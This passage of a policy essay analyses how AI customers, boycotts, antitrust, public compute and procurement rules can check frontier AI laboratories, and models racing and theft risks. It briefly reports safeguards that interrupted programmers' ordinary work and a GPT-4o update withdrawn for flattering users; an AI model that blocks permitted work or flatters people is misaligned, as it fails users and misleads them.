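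On 19 August OpenAI announced a way to look for misuse across requests while keeping zero retention (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic changed its retention rule on 1 September, 84 days after introducing it. Its new system lets businesses store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for signs of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention. Anthropic kept 30-day retention as the default for other businesses.

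Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, takes Anthropic's decision to drop the requirement as a sign that business customers are beginning to influence how laboratories design their safeguards. That is probably right. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the 100 largest American companies. These customers spend a lot and could have switched to another provider, and the exit game predicts that complaints will work under those conditions.

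OpenAI's announcement came only 13 days before Anthropic's, too late to have prompted the whole design. It may, however, have led Anthropic to introduce the temporary exemption sooner. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to settle a dispute with its largest customers.

The July report does not isolate the effect of the retention rule either, because the founders had other grievances. In April Anthropic had launched a design tool that competed with one of its own partners, Figma, and some founders concluded that it might compete with them too. Others left over price or the refusals. Joseph Perla, the founder of a model-routing company, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Fable 5.1 addressed several of these complaints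 at once. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the model cost about 25 per cent less for typical work and its hacking safeguards interrupted programmers about 60 per cent less often.

Hacking victims also have an interest in those records, but they had no part in these talks. If a bank employee used Fable 5 to plan a theft, the warning would now go to the bank, which might handle it well or might prefer to keep it quiet.

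### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, began in January 2026. Its first complaints included political donations by OpenAI's leadership and the US immigration agency's use of a GPT-4 tool in hiring. It grew much larger at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use.

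The best figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks apps. Kara Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that Americans removed the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and on 2 March its American downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

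The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its American daily users fell by 13 per cent that Saturday, but fewer people use it at weekends, and the total was only 2 per cent below the previous week's. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3 per cent on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's.

Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising, so they show how sharp the reaction was but not how long it lasted. Card records studied by Egan and colleagues give a rough later comparison, with nearly five times as many American consumers paying OpenAI in April 2026 as were paying Anthropic. The campaign may have brought Claude many new customers, but it had not come close to ending ChatGPT's lead.

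The boycott's organisers claimed 2.5 million participants, but that figure doesn't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, it included people who had pledged to stop using the app or had only shared news of the boycott. ChatGPT was also losing ground before the Pentagon deal. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, notes that its share of the American market for chatbot apps fell from 69 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent a year later. Rivals had improved, and OpenAI had annoyed some users by putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Some of Claude's new users may have come because Anthropic mocked those advertisements during the Super Bowl.

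OpenAI kept the contract, but Altman called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", according to TechPlugged, and within days the company announced extra wording against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. That wording cannot be attributed to the customers alone, because hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had just signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

### How large a boycott has to be

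Alberto considers the boycott negligible for OpenAI, which had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers. He cites an experiment with groups of 20 people in which a committed minority changed the group's habits once it made up 25 per cent of the group. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 225 million people, though Alberto admits that the threshold for giving up a product could be lower.

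A campaign to change one decision should be judged by whether it costs the company more than the decision earns. OpenAI's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Fortune (2026), and a subscriber on the $20-a-month plan pays $240 a year. If about 830,000 of these subscribers had stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost about as much revenue as the whole contract could bring in. That is less than 2 per cent of all its subscribers and a third of the number QuitGPT claimed.

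The real threshold was probably higher, because OpenAI saves on computing when a subscriber leaves, and many of those who cancel come back. The contract also brought good relations with a government that had just tried to scare off Anthropic's other customers. Even so, a campaign by ordinary subscribers could plausibly outweigh a contract of this size, though not one worth $20 billion.

| What customers objected to | What the company changed | How soon | What it kept |
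|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of GPT-4o | Restored it for paying users | Within days | Its plan to retire the model, which it did six months later |
| Hidden limits in Fable 5 | Made them visible | 1 day | The limits |
| 30-day data retention | Exempted eligible businesses | 84 days | The rule, as a default |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Added wording on surveillance | Within days | The contract |

The quick concessions were easy to make. Anthropic could promise within an afternoon to disclose its limits, but changing the retention rule required a new system, which it built for customers who had both money and alternatives. These disputes also became famous, partly because the companies responded. Disputes in which customers left and nothing changed are harder to find, so companies probably concede less often than these cases suggest.

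### Harms that leaving cannot reach

Suppose someone applies for a job at the US immigration agency, and the GPT-4 tool mentioned in Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* helps screen the application. Cancelling ChatGPT would not change how the tool treats the applicant, because OpenAI's customer is the agency, which may be satisfied with the tool.

Much of the harm that people fear from AI would affect people who cannot avoid it by cancelling a service. Residents cannot opt out if a police force uses a model to choose which homes to search, and neither can a villager whom a drone has mistaken for a soldier. Someone who never uses a chatbot still lives under a government that other people elected after asking chatbots for advice. A saver who avoids AI can still lose money if banks' trading systems all sell at once.

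Hirschman saw the same limit in public goods, such as clean air or national defence, which everyone in a place shares whether or not they pay. The parents in his school example can take their child out of a state school, but they still live among the people it teaches and will suffer if the school gets worse. Hirschman thought this gave some people a reason to stay and fight for improvements, particularly if their leaving would make things worse.

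Hirschman's argument about the lazy monopoly applies to a few of an AI company's customers. A large bank that objects to how its provider treats the public may do more good by staying and bargaining, because leaving would leave the provider with less demanding customers. A single subscriber has no such influence, but not wanting to pay for something they think is wrong is a respectable reason to leave, even if leaving changes nothing.

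### Why people who object may still stay

People can also fail to act together even when it would work. A company might earn $48 million a year selling surveillance software to the police and $240 a year from each of its subscribers. It would give up the police contract if 200,000 subscribers left, since it would lose $48 million a year in subscriptions. A million subscribers object to the contract, and ending it would be worth $200 to each of them. Leaving would cost each of them $60 in lost time and a worse chatbot.

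The objectors should clearly act together. If 200,000 leave, it costs them $12 million in total, and the million objectors gain $200 million. But each subscriber's departure matters only if it brings the total to 200,000. Even at a generous one-in-a-thousand chance of that, leaving costs $60 for an expected gain of 20 cents. A subscriber who considers only these sums will stay and hope that others leave. If everyone reasons this way, nobody leaves and the contract continues.

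This is a collective action problem, and easier switching does not solve it by itself. The cost of leaving would have to fall from $60 to less than 20 cents before a purely calculating user would leave. Real people are less calculating, and many left ChatGPT out of anger or principle. Having a second app already installed may also have helped. According to Alberto, about one in five chatbot users had one, up from one in 20 at the end of 2023.

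An organiser can improve the odds with conditional pledges, in which subscribers promise to leave only if 200,000 people sign, so nobody pays $60 for a campaign that fails. If the company believed the pledges, it might give way once the total was reached, before anyone had left. QuitGPT's count of 2.5 million would have been a weak threat of this kind because OpenAI could not tell how many were subscribers who would cancel.

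Large buyers avoid much of the problem of coordinating individual users. The University of New South Wales, for example, could move more than 80,000 students and staff off ChatGPT with one decision. A few dozen universities or city governments could have the same effect as millions of separate cancellations, and they could agree on terms much more easily.

### When voice has to do the work

Organised departure can work when one company makes the decision and needs the money of people who object to it, as in the imagined police contract. It works badly if another supplier would take the work. If OpenAI's customers had forced it to give up the Pentagon contract, the Pentagon could have asked another laboratory, just as it had turned to OpenAI when Anthropic refused, and the boycott would have had to start again.

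A law can bind both the buyer and all the suppliers. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI, including predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. The ban protects people who have never used a chatbot, and companies that obey it don't lose business to less scrupulous rivals. But the Act exempts military and national-security uses, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one involving the Pentagon.

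For those uses, people depend mainly on elections, parliaments and courts. Voting has a collective action problem too, since one vote rarely decides an election. But voting takes an hour, which is easier than giving up a favourite product for a year, and many people consider it a duty. It also gives a say to people who could not hurt an AI company by leaving because they never paid it anything. Voting does not help the villager under the drone, who usually has no vote in the country that sent it.

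User representation is better suited to decisions about the product itself, such as when to retire a model or how long to keep customers' data. Customers in the four disputes never had what Frey and Schneider call effective voice, a say with binding force. The companies decided whom to listen to, and OpenAI was free to retire GPT-4o after restoring it. An elected panel of users with the power to delay a retirement by a year would have given the #Keep4o campaigners more protection than Altman's goodwill did.

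Frey and Schneider describe a revolt on the discussion site Reddit by the moderators who run its forums, which brought down the chief executive. Like chatbot users, the moderators had no vote, but the site relied on their unpaid work. Most chatbot users can withhold only their subscriptions, and free users don't have even that, so formal rights would matter more to them.

Users' representatives would argue for what users want, though, and that is sometimes bad for users or for others. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, and some users would probably have voted to keep it. Subscribers might also accept a contract with the police that kept their own prices down. A panel meant to protect the people policed under such a contract would need members who had never been customers.

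## Laws and public investment to keep several providers available

Governments can try to keep several AI laboratories in business by blocking mergers, splitting companies up, requiring them to serve all customers, building public alternatives and spending their own AI budgets differently. An elected panel of users could restrain a laboratory, but it would not give anyone another laboratory to use.

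In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) set out the fullest legal programme for keeping several providers available. They want governments to set rules for AI companies in advance, as they did for railways and telephone networks, because lawsuits against an established monopoly tend to come too late. They argue that AI does not change too fast for such rules, since the industry's basic structure is fairly stable. This is convincing for chips and cloud computing, where the same few companies have led for years, but less so for models, where the lead often changes hands.

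### Reviewing mergers and partnerships

Merger review protects the first condition of exit, a good enough alternative, by stopping the leader from buying it. American agencies screen mergers partly with the concentration index. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

If two laboratories with 18 and 10 per cent of the market for frontier models merged, the index would rise by 360 points, from about 1,150 on Akimitsu's estimate to about 1,510. Under their guidelines, the agencies presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the new firm over 30 per cent of the market. This merger would not trigger that presumption, because the index would stay below 1,800 and the new firm would have 28 per cent of the market. That would be true even if a hospital defending its network had no other good alternatives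 to the market leader. The agencies could still challenge the merger, but they would have to prove the harm in other ways.

Antitrust review has stopped at least one important merger in the AI supply chain. Nvidia gave up its planned $40 billion purchase of Arm in February 2022, two months after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. Many of Nvidia's competitors use Arm's processor designs.

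AI companies have found ways to combine without formally merging. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small laboratory, and reportedly paid it about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that this counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission dropped its inquiry after a court ruled that the Commission could not review deals that fell outside member states' merger laws.

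The British authority also looked at Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral, and at Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It concluded that none of the four qualified for a merger investigation. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

In November 2024 the US Justice Department, which had won a case against Google's search monopoly, asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money, and the department withdrew the request in March 2025. That September the judge let Google keep the stake but banned exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, so Google cannot pay a phone maker to keep ChatGPT off its phones.

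Anthropic had a self-interested reason to object, but its objection had merit. Money from a cloud company makes a laboratory less independent, but it may also keep the laboratory in business. Merger review does not help a laboratory that is running out of money, and one that is a year behind the leader might be in that position.

### Splitting cloud, model and application businesses

Narechania and Sitaraman would go further and bar cloud companies from selling models and applications. A cloud company would rent out computing power much as a utility sells electricity, and would have no model of its own to favour. This would also help meet the first condition, because a new laboratory could grow without relying on a competitor's data centres.

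Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. Otherwise a railway that owned a coal mine could carry its own coal on better terms than a competitor's. Such a rule is easy to enforce because a company either runs the forbidden business or does not. But in 1909 the Supreme Court interpreted the Act narrowly, allowing a railway to carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned. A law that made Google sell its laboratory but let it keep a large stake in the buyer would have the same weakness.

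Separation could also reduce the number of strong laboratories. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and sells applications that use it. On its own, Gemini's developer would have to pay market prices for compute and find investors to cover its losses. It might manage this, since OpenAI and Anthropic did, but both relied on cloud companies for much of their early funding.

A separate rule could keep model developers out of applications. Anthropic could then sell Claude to companies that make programming tools but could not sell a programming tool itself. Those companies would no longer have to compete with their supplier, but programmers would lose tools that model developers design around their own models. Neither kind of separation would reduce a lead that came from better research.

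### Equal treatment as a weaker substitute

Governments could instead let a company keep all its businesses but require it to treat outsiders as it treats its own businesses. Narechania and Sitaraman would adapt utility rules, which require a company to publish its prices, charge everyone the same and accept all customers, with limited exceptions. They would consider such rules for chips while chips are scarce, for cloud services, and for models that customers reach through an API. These rules support the third condition of exit, because a customer can move only if another supplier will accept it.

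A rule requiring equal prices is hard to enforce. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 on the compute for a job and charges every laboratory $14, including its own. Its laboratory then sells the finished work for $13. The laboratory loses $1 on paper, but the company as a whole makes $3, while a rival that matched the price would lose $1. A regulator would have to examine the company's accounts to notice. Rivals might notice sooner, but Narechania and Sitaraman point out that they may be afraid to report a company they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore prefer separation to equal treatment. They still consider equal treatment useful alongside separation, because even a cloud company with no model of its own could refuse a customer or charge too much.

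The EU is closest to applying such rules to cloud services. If it designates Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers, the two companies will have six months to comply with the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how gatekeepers can favour their own products. Stan reports that fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide sales, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches. The European Commission preliminarily found that both clouds keep a large share of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems.

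Amazon replies that the Data Act already regulates cloud services and that more rules could deter investment in Europe. *Clouded Judgment*, a brief from the law and economics think tank ICLE, argues that the Commission has mistaken large size for being a gateway between businesses and their customers. The Commission has some doubts too, since it opened a separate investigation into whether the Digital Markets Act's duties work for cloud services.

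The process is also slow. The Commission opened the cases in November 2025, and even a decision in December 2026 would not take full effect until June 2027. At the recent pace, the best models would gain about 22 points on Epoch AI's index in those 19 months, which is more than the lead held by a laboratory one year ahead.

Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest making competitors use *federated learning*, in which they train a shared model together while each keeps its data on its own computers. This would remove the leader's advantage in data. But the competitors' products would then share a model, so a customer who left one because of its mistakes could find the same mistakes in the next.

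### What a duty to supply would have done for Windsurf

Windsurf, an American start-up, sold a coding tool that let programmers choose between AI models, and Claude was popular with them. In June 2025 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice before cutting off nearly all its direct access to several Claude models. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for long-term customers.

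Windsurf bought some access to Claude from other companies, offered a discount on Gemini and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire Mohan and some colleagues, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude under the new owner.

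A duty to give 60 days' notice would have given Windsurf time to arrange replacement capacity before it lost Claude. Anthropic could still have stopped supplying Claude, but the notice would have made the move easier, which is the second condition of exit. Sixty days is longer than the whole episode lasted, since Cognition bought Windsurf about six weeks after the cut-off.

A duty to serve everyone equally would have done more. If Anthropic had enough compute for only 80 per cent of demand, it could have given every customer 80 per cent of what they asked for. The exceptions are difficult. It seems reasonable to let a laboratory refuse a direct competitor, which might use the access to distill its model. But laboratories now sell programming and design tools, so they could call almost any application company a competitor. A better rule might require the laboratory to serve such companies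 but let it forbid them to train models on its model's answers.

The notice requirement also needs an exception. A laboratory that catches a customer using its model to break into hospital computer systems should suspend the customer at once rather than wait 60 days. The law could allow this if the laboratory gave its reasons and an independent body reviewed them within a few days.

Parts of such a duty exist in Europe. Since 2020, online marketplaces and app stores in the EU have normally had to give a business 30 days' notice, with reasons, before ending its access. The rule does not cover companies that buy a model through an API, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the rule. American law, with narrow exceptions, does not require a company to deal with its competitors. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2004 in a case about Verizon's telephone network.

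The European Commission's order that made Meta reopen WhatsApp to rival assistants is the closest thing to a duty to supply in AI. It restored the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. The Commission used interim measures, a power that Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) describes as "historically underused", and it acted fast by its own standards. It opened the case in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections in February and April 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Meta offered a month of free access in May (Morningstar, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*), and the Commission issued the order in June.

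That was almost eight months after Meta changed its terms. Windsurf went from losing Claude to being split between two buyers in a fifth of that time, so a start-up in its position needs a right that applies automatically.

### Public computers and public models

A *public option* is a service that the state provides alongside private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman propose one for cloud computing, which would give laboratories, universities and small firms an alternative if private clouds overcharged them. They expect it to add only marginally to competition. Competition may also improve the public service. A 1977 study found that Minneapolis's municipal refuse collectors became more efficient once private firms were also collecting refuse in the city.

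Several governments have begun to fund or plan public computing for AI. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips, in 2025. Japan has paid for a supercomputer that AI companies can use. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute. Since January 2024, the United States has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that such a programme could end up renting machines from the big cloud companies for researchers to use. This would help the researchers, but they would still depend on the same few suppliers.

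Subsidies may add capacity without adding providers. The American CHIPS Act committed $52.7 billion to semiconductors, and officials aimed for at least two large clusters of advanced chip factories but did not require different companies to run them. If one company owned both clusters, the second could keep supplying buyers after an earthquake hit the first, but it would not give them another company to buy from.

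Their small size limits what public computers can do. Isambard-AI has about a hundredth as many chips as Colossus 2 in the United States. A public cloud also needs spare capacity to restrain private prices, because a customer whose provider doubles its price cannot move to a machine that is fully booked. But governments find it hard to justify idle computers, and the machines will fill up quickly if they cost less to use than private clouds.

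Capacity is less of a problem for public models because others can run copies. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus and published its weights, training data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and fits on one ordinary accelerator when stored at 4 bits. Apertus was well behind the frontier when it came out, so it is an alternative for a company that needs to sort invoices, but not for a bank that trades against rivals using better models. Public models also need a new version every year or two, which makes them easy for a government to abandon.

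The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questions public investment in AI. It argues that the case for large-scale AI usually rests on poorly supported growth forecasts, and it wants a public innovation agenda that is not centred on AI. For people who need AI mainly because everyone else has adopted it, well-staffed services that work without AI may be the better public option.

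### What large buyers can require

Governments and large companies can also create alternatives through what they buy. If a health service gives a fifth of its work to a second supplier, the contract helps keep that supplier in business. It also makes it easier for the health service to switch, provided the second supplier does real work.

In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts, with contracts worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. In 2024 it judged Boeing's capsule too risky to bring home the first two people who had flown on it, and they returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. If NASA had hired only one company, it might well have chosen Boeing, which had far more experience.

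The best existing rule on planning to leave a supplier is in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Since January 2025 it has required banks and insurers to have documented and sufficiently tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. A bank that uses an AI lab's model for fraud checks should therefore know how it would manage without that model. However, if 50 banks all chose the same lab as their backup, their plans could all fail together.

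American rules are looser. Narechania and Sitaraman quote a 2023 draft from the White House budget office that told agencies not to "improperly entrench incumbents" when they buy AI. The Trump administration's version, from April 2025, tells agencies to use contract terms on moving data and models to guard against lock-in. Four months later, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, and Google charged 47 cents. At those prices an agency can try all three, but it may build its work around one of them before it learns the regular price.

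A customer may need months to switch AI providers even if it already has contracts with others. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but after its dispute with Anthropic it still gave itself six months to replace Claude.

### Why more laboratories could mean more danger

All these measures aim to keep more laboratories near the frontier, and many people who worry about AI think that would make the world less safe. In a simple example, n equally good laboratories are each close to finishing a model worth 100 to whoever releases it first. Each can spend three more months testing its model or skip the tests. If they all test, each has the same chance of releasing first, so testing is worth 100/n. A laboratory that skips the tests while the others do them is sure to release first, but has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that destroys the prize,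 so skipping is worth 90.

A laboratory with no rivals tests, because testing is worth 100 to it and skipping the tests is worth 90. With two laboratories, testing is worth only 50 to each, so either one gains 40 by skipping if the other tests. With five, a laboratory gains 70 by skipping if the others test. If all n laboratories skip, each gets 90/n, which is less than the 100/n each would get if they all tested. Everyone else bears the risk of an accident and gets none of the prize.

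*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, reached a similar result with a fuller model, in which extra teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger. It also found that teams may take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, so public tests that let customers compare AI models could also lead developers to take more risks.

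Each extra laboratory is also another place from which a dangerous model could escape. If thieves have a 3 per cent chance each year of stealing any given laboratory's best model, the chance of at least one theft a year among five laboratories is about 14 per cent.

There is evidence that competition affects safety decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. But competition does not always lead laboratories to rush. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed a new model over safety concerns even though Anthropic was close behind or ahead on every index, as Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports. In the same month Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. This is what we would expect from the example if a laboratory wants to test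 but fears losing.

The objection is serious, and easier switching does not answer it, because customers who leave for whichever model is best this month give laboratories a reason to release early. Whether several laboratories are safer than one depends on which danger is greater. The risk of theft and accidents depends mostly on the most careless laboratory, and adding laboratories makes it more likely that one will be careless. But abuse of power is harder to resist when the strongest laboratory has no rivals. A sole laboratory could also be careless, and no competitor's researchers would be there to find its mistakes.

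### The case for a single project

Some people would concentrate the most advanced AI work in one project. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted that the American government would take charge of such a project, partly because start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies. Later that year, the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would instead allow only one international body to develop the most advanced AI.

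A single project would end the race among the laboratories it absorbed. It could test models for as long as necessary, guard one set of weights instead of five, and put all the chips and the best safety researchers to work on the same problem. Elected politicians could supervise it directly, whereas they now learn about most models when companies choose to tell them.

Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought considered these claims in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed a single project. Merging American laboratories would end the race between them but could intensify the one with China, which might see the project as a bid for military dominance. One project might be easier to guard, but it would attract more determined spies. The clearest effect would be to concentrate power, since whoever controlled the project would face no domestic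 competitor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adds that rival states might sabotage a project that seemed about to give one country a decisive lead.

A national project would also damage almost every kind of exit. Customers would have no other supplier of frontier AI. A researcher who objected to the project's direction could resign, but could not do the same work elsewhere in the country or found a company like Anthropic. The government would own and regulate the system and be one of its main users, so an official who wanted to misuse it would have fewer people to persuade.

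An international project would spread control more widely, but the nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the authority was running. A country a year ahead in AI would have the same reason to delay giving up its lead, and that would make other countries distrust it.

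### Licensed developers and shared ownership

As a middle course between open competition and a single project, governments could license several developers and hold them all to the same safety rules. In the example above, if each of two laboratories expects the other to obey, an expected penalty of more than 40 for skipping tests makes testing the better choice. With five laboratories, the penalty has to exceed 70. Rules can therefore make competition safer, but they have to be tougher when there are more competitors. A fine of $1 million would not deter a laboratory from skipping tests to win a prize worth billions, but the threat of losing its licence might.

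Aviation works roughly this way. Boeing and Airbus compete for airlines' orders, and neither can sell an airliner that regulators have not certified. But licensing can fail. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to market to compete with a new Airbus model, and the American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. AI regulators would also be tempted to let companies check their own products, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them.

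A licence also costs money, which a large laboratory can more easily afford. If the leading company helped write the rules, those rules might keep out the competitors that customers need. The American government has so far relied mostly on voluntary promises. Technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House in September 2026, a day before news broke that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating them (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). That investigation concerns dangers to consumers, so it could make AI products safer without creating any new alternative.

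Another middle position is to accept that there may be one leading system and share its ownership. Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill have suggested Intelsat as a model. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, and the American share was originally 61 per cent. From 1973 each member's share depended on how much it used the system. Members gained a say but gave up some freedom to leave, because they had to consult Intelsat before setting up a competing international service. A shared AI system would probably involve the same trade-off.

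Users could also own the system. Narechania and Sitaraman describe how American states in the early nineteenth century chartered monopolies to run canals, turnpikes and banks, then limited large shareholders' votes so that the people who used the service kept control. Owners who are also customers have little reason to overcharge themselves. They imagine a research cloud owned by universities, governments and non-profits, or a foundation model that its users govern. This would give customers an effective say where they could not leave. It would not protect people who never used the model, and a cooperative would struggle to raise the billions that a frontier model costs.

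### Three measures against a laboratory one year ahead

Suppose one laboratory is a year ahead of all others and has 900 customers like the company that sorts invoices and 100 like the bank. Its system is worth 100 a month to each customer, and moving costs each 10 a month. A rival's model is worth 95 to the invoice company but only 30 to the bank, which has to keep up with other traders. By the earlier formula, the leader can worsen its terms by 15 a month (5 + 10) before the invoice company leaves and by 80 (70 + 10) before the bank does.

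The government considers three measures. A duty to supply would require the laboratory to serve everyone on the same published terms. A public model would be worth 90 to the invoice company and nothing to the bank. A procurement rule would require each customer to keep a second supplier and a tested plan for switching, which reduces the switching cost from 10 a month to 2. The table shows the most each customer could lose per month while rival laboratories are in business and after they have all closed.

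| Measure | Invoice company, rivals open | Bank, rivals open | Invoice company, rivals closed | Bank, rivals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Duty to supply on equal terms | 15 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Public model | 15 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Second supplier and tested plan | 7 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Duty to supply and public model together | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

The duty to supply helps the bank most while the laboratory has rivals. The laboratory would earn 15,000 a month by charging all 1,000 customers 15 each, but only 8,000 by charging 80, because the invoice companies would leave and only the banks would stay. It therefore charges 15. It could get round the rule by selling traders a special edition at a higher price, so a regulator would have to watch for versions that differ only in name.

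If the rivals close, equal terms do not help, because the laboratory can take 100 from everyone. The tested plan does not help either, because there is no rival left to switch to. The public model still works, but by itself it protects only the invoice company. Combined with the duty to supply, it also protects the bank, even though the bank has no use for the public model, because the laboratory would earn 20,000 by taking 20 from everyone but only 10,000 by taking 100 from the banks alone.

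These figures concern price. If the laboratory wanted to cut the bank off, the duty to supply could prevent or at least delay that, while the tested plan would move the bank quickly to a model worth 30. If the order came from the government that controlled the laboratory, that government could suspend the duty, and a second supplier in the same country might also have to obey, but a public model on a foreign customer's own computers would keep running.

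The laboratory might also stop selling its best model and use it only for its own research or trading. None of the three measures would then restrain it, because it would have no customers to lose for that model. A government could order the laboratory to sell the model, but that would be reckless if the model were dangerous. The government could instead inspect models that laboratories use internally. California's SB 53 is a small step towards this because it requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
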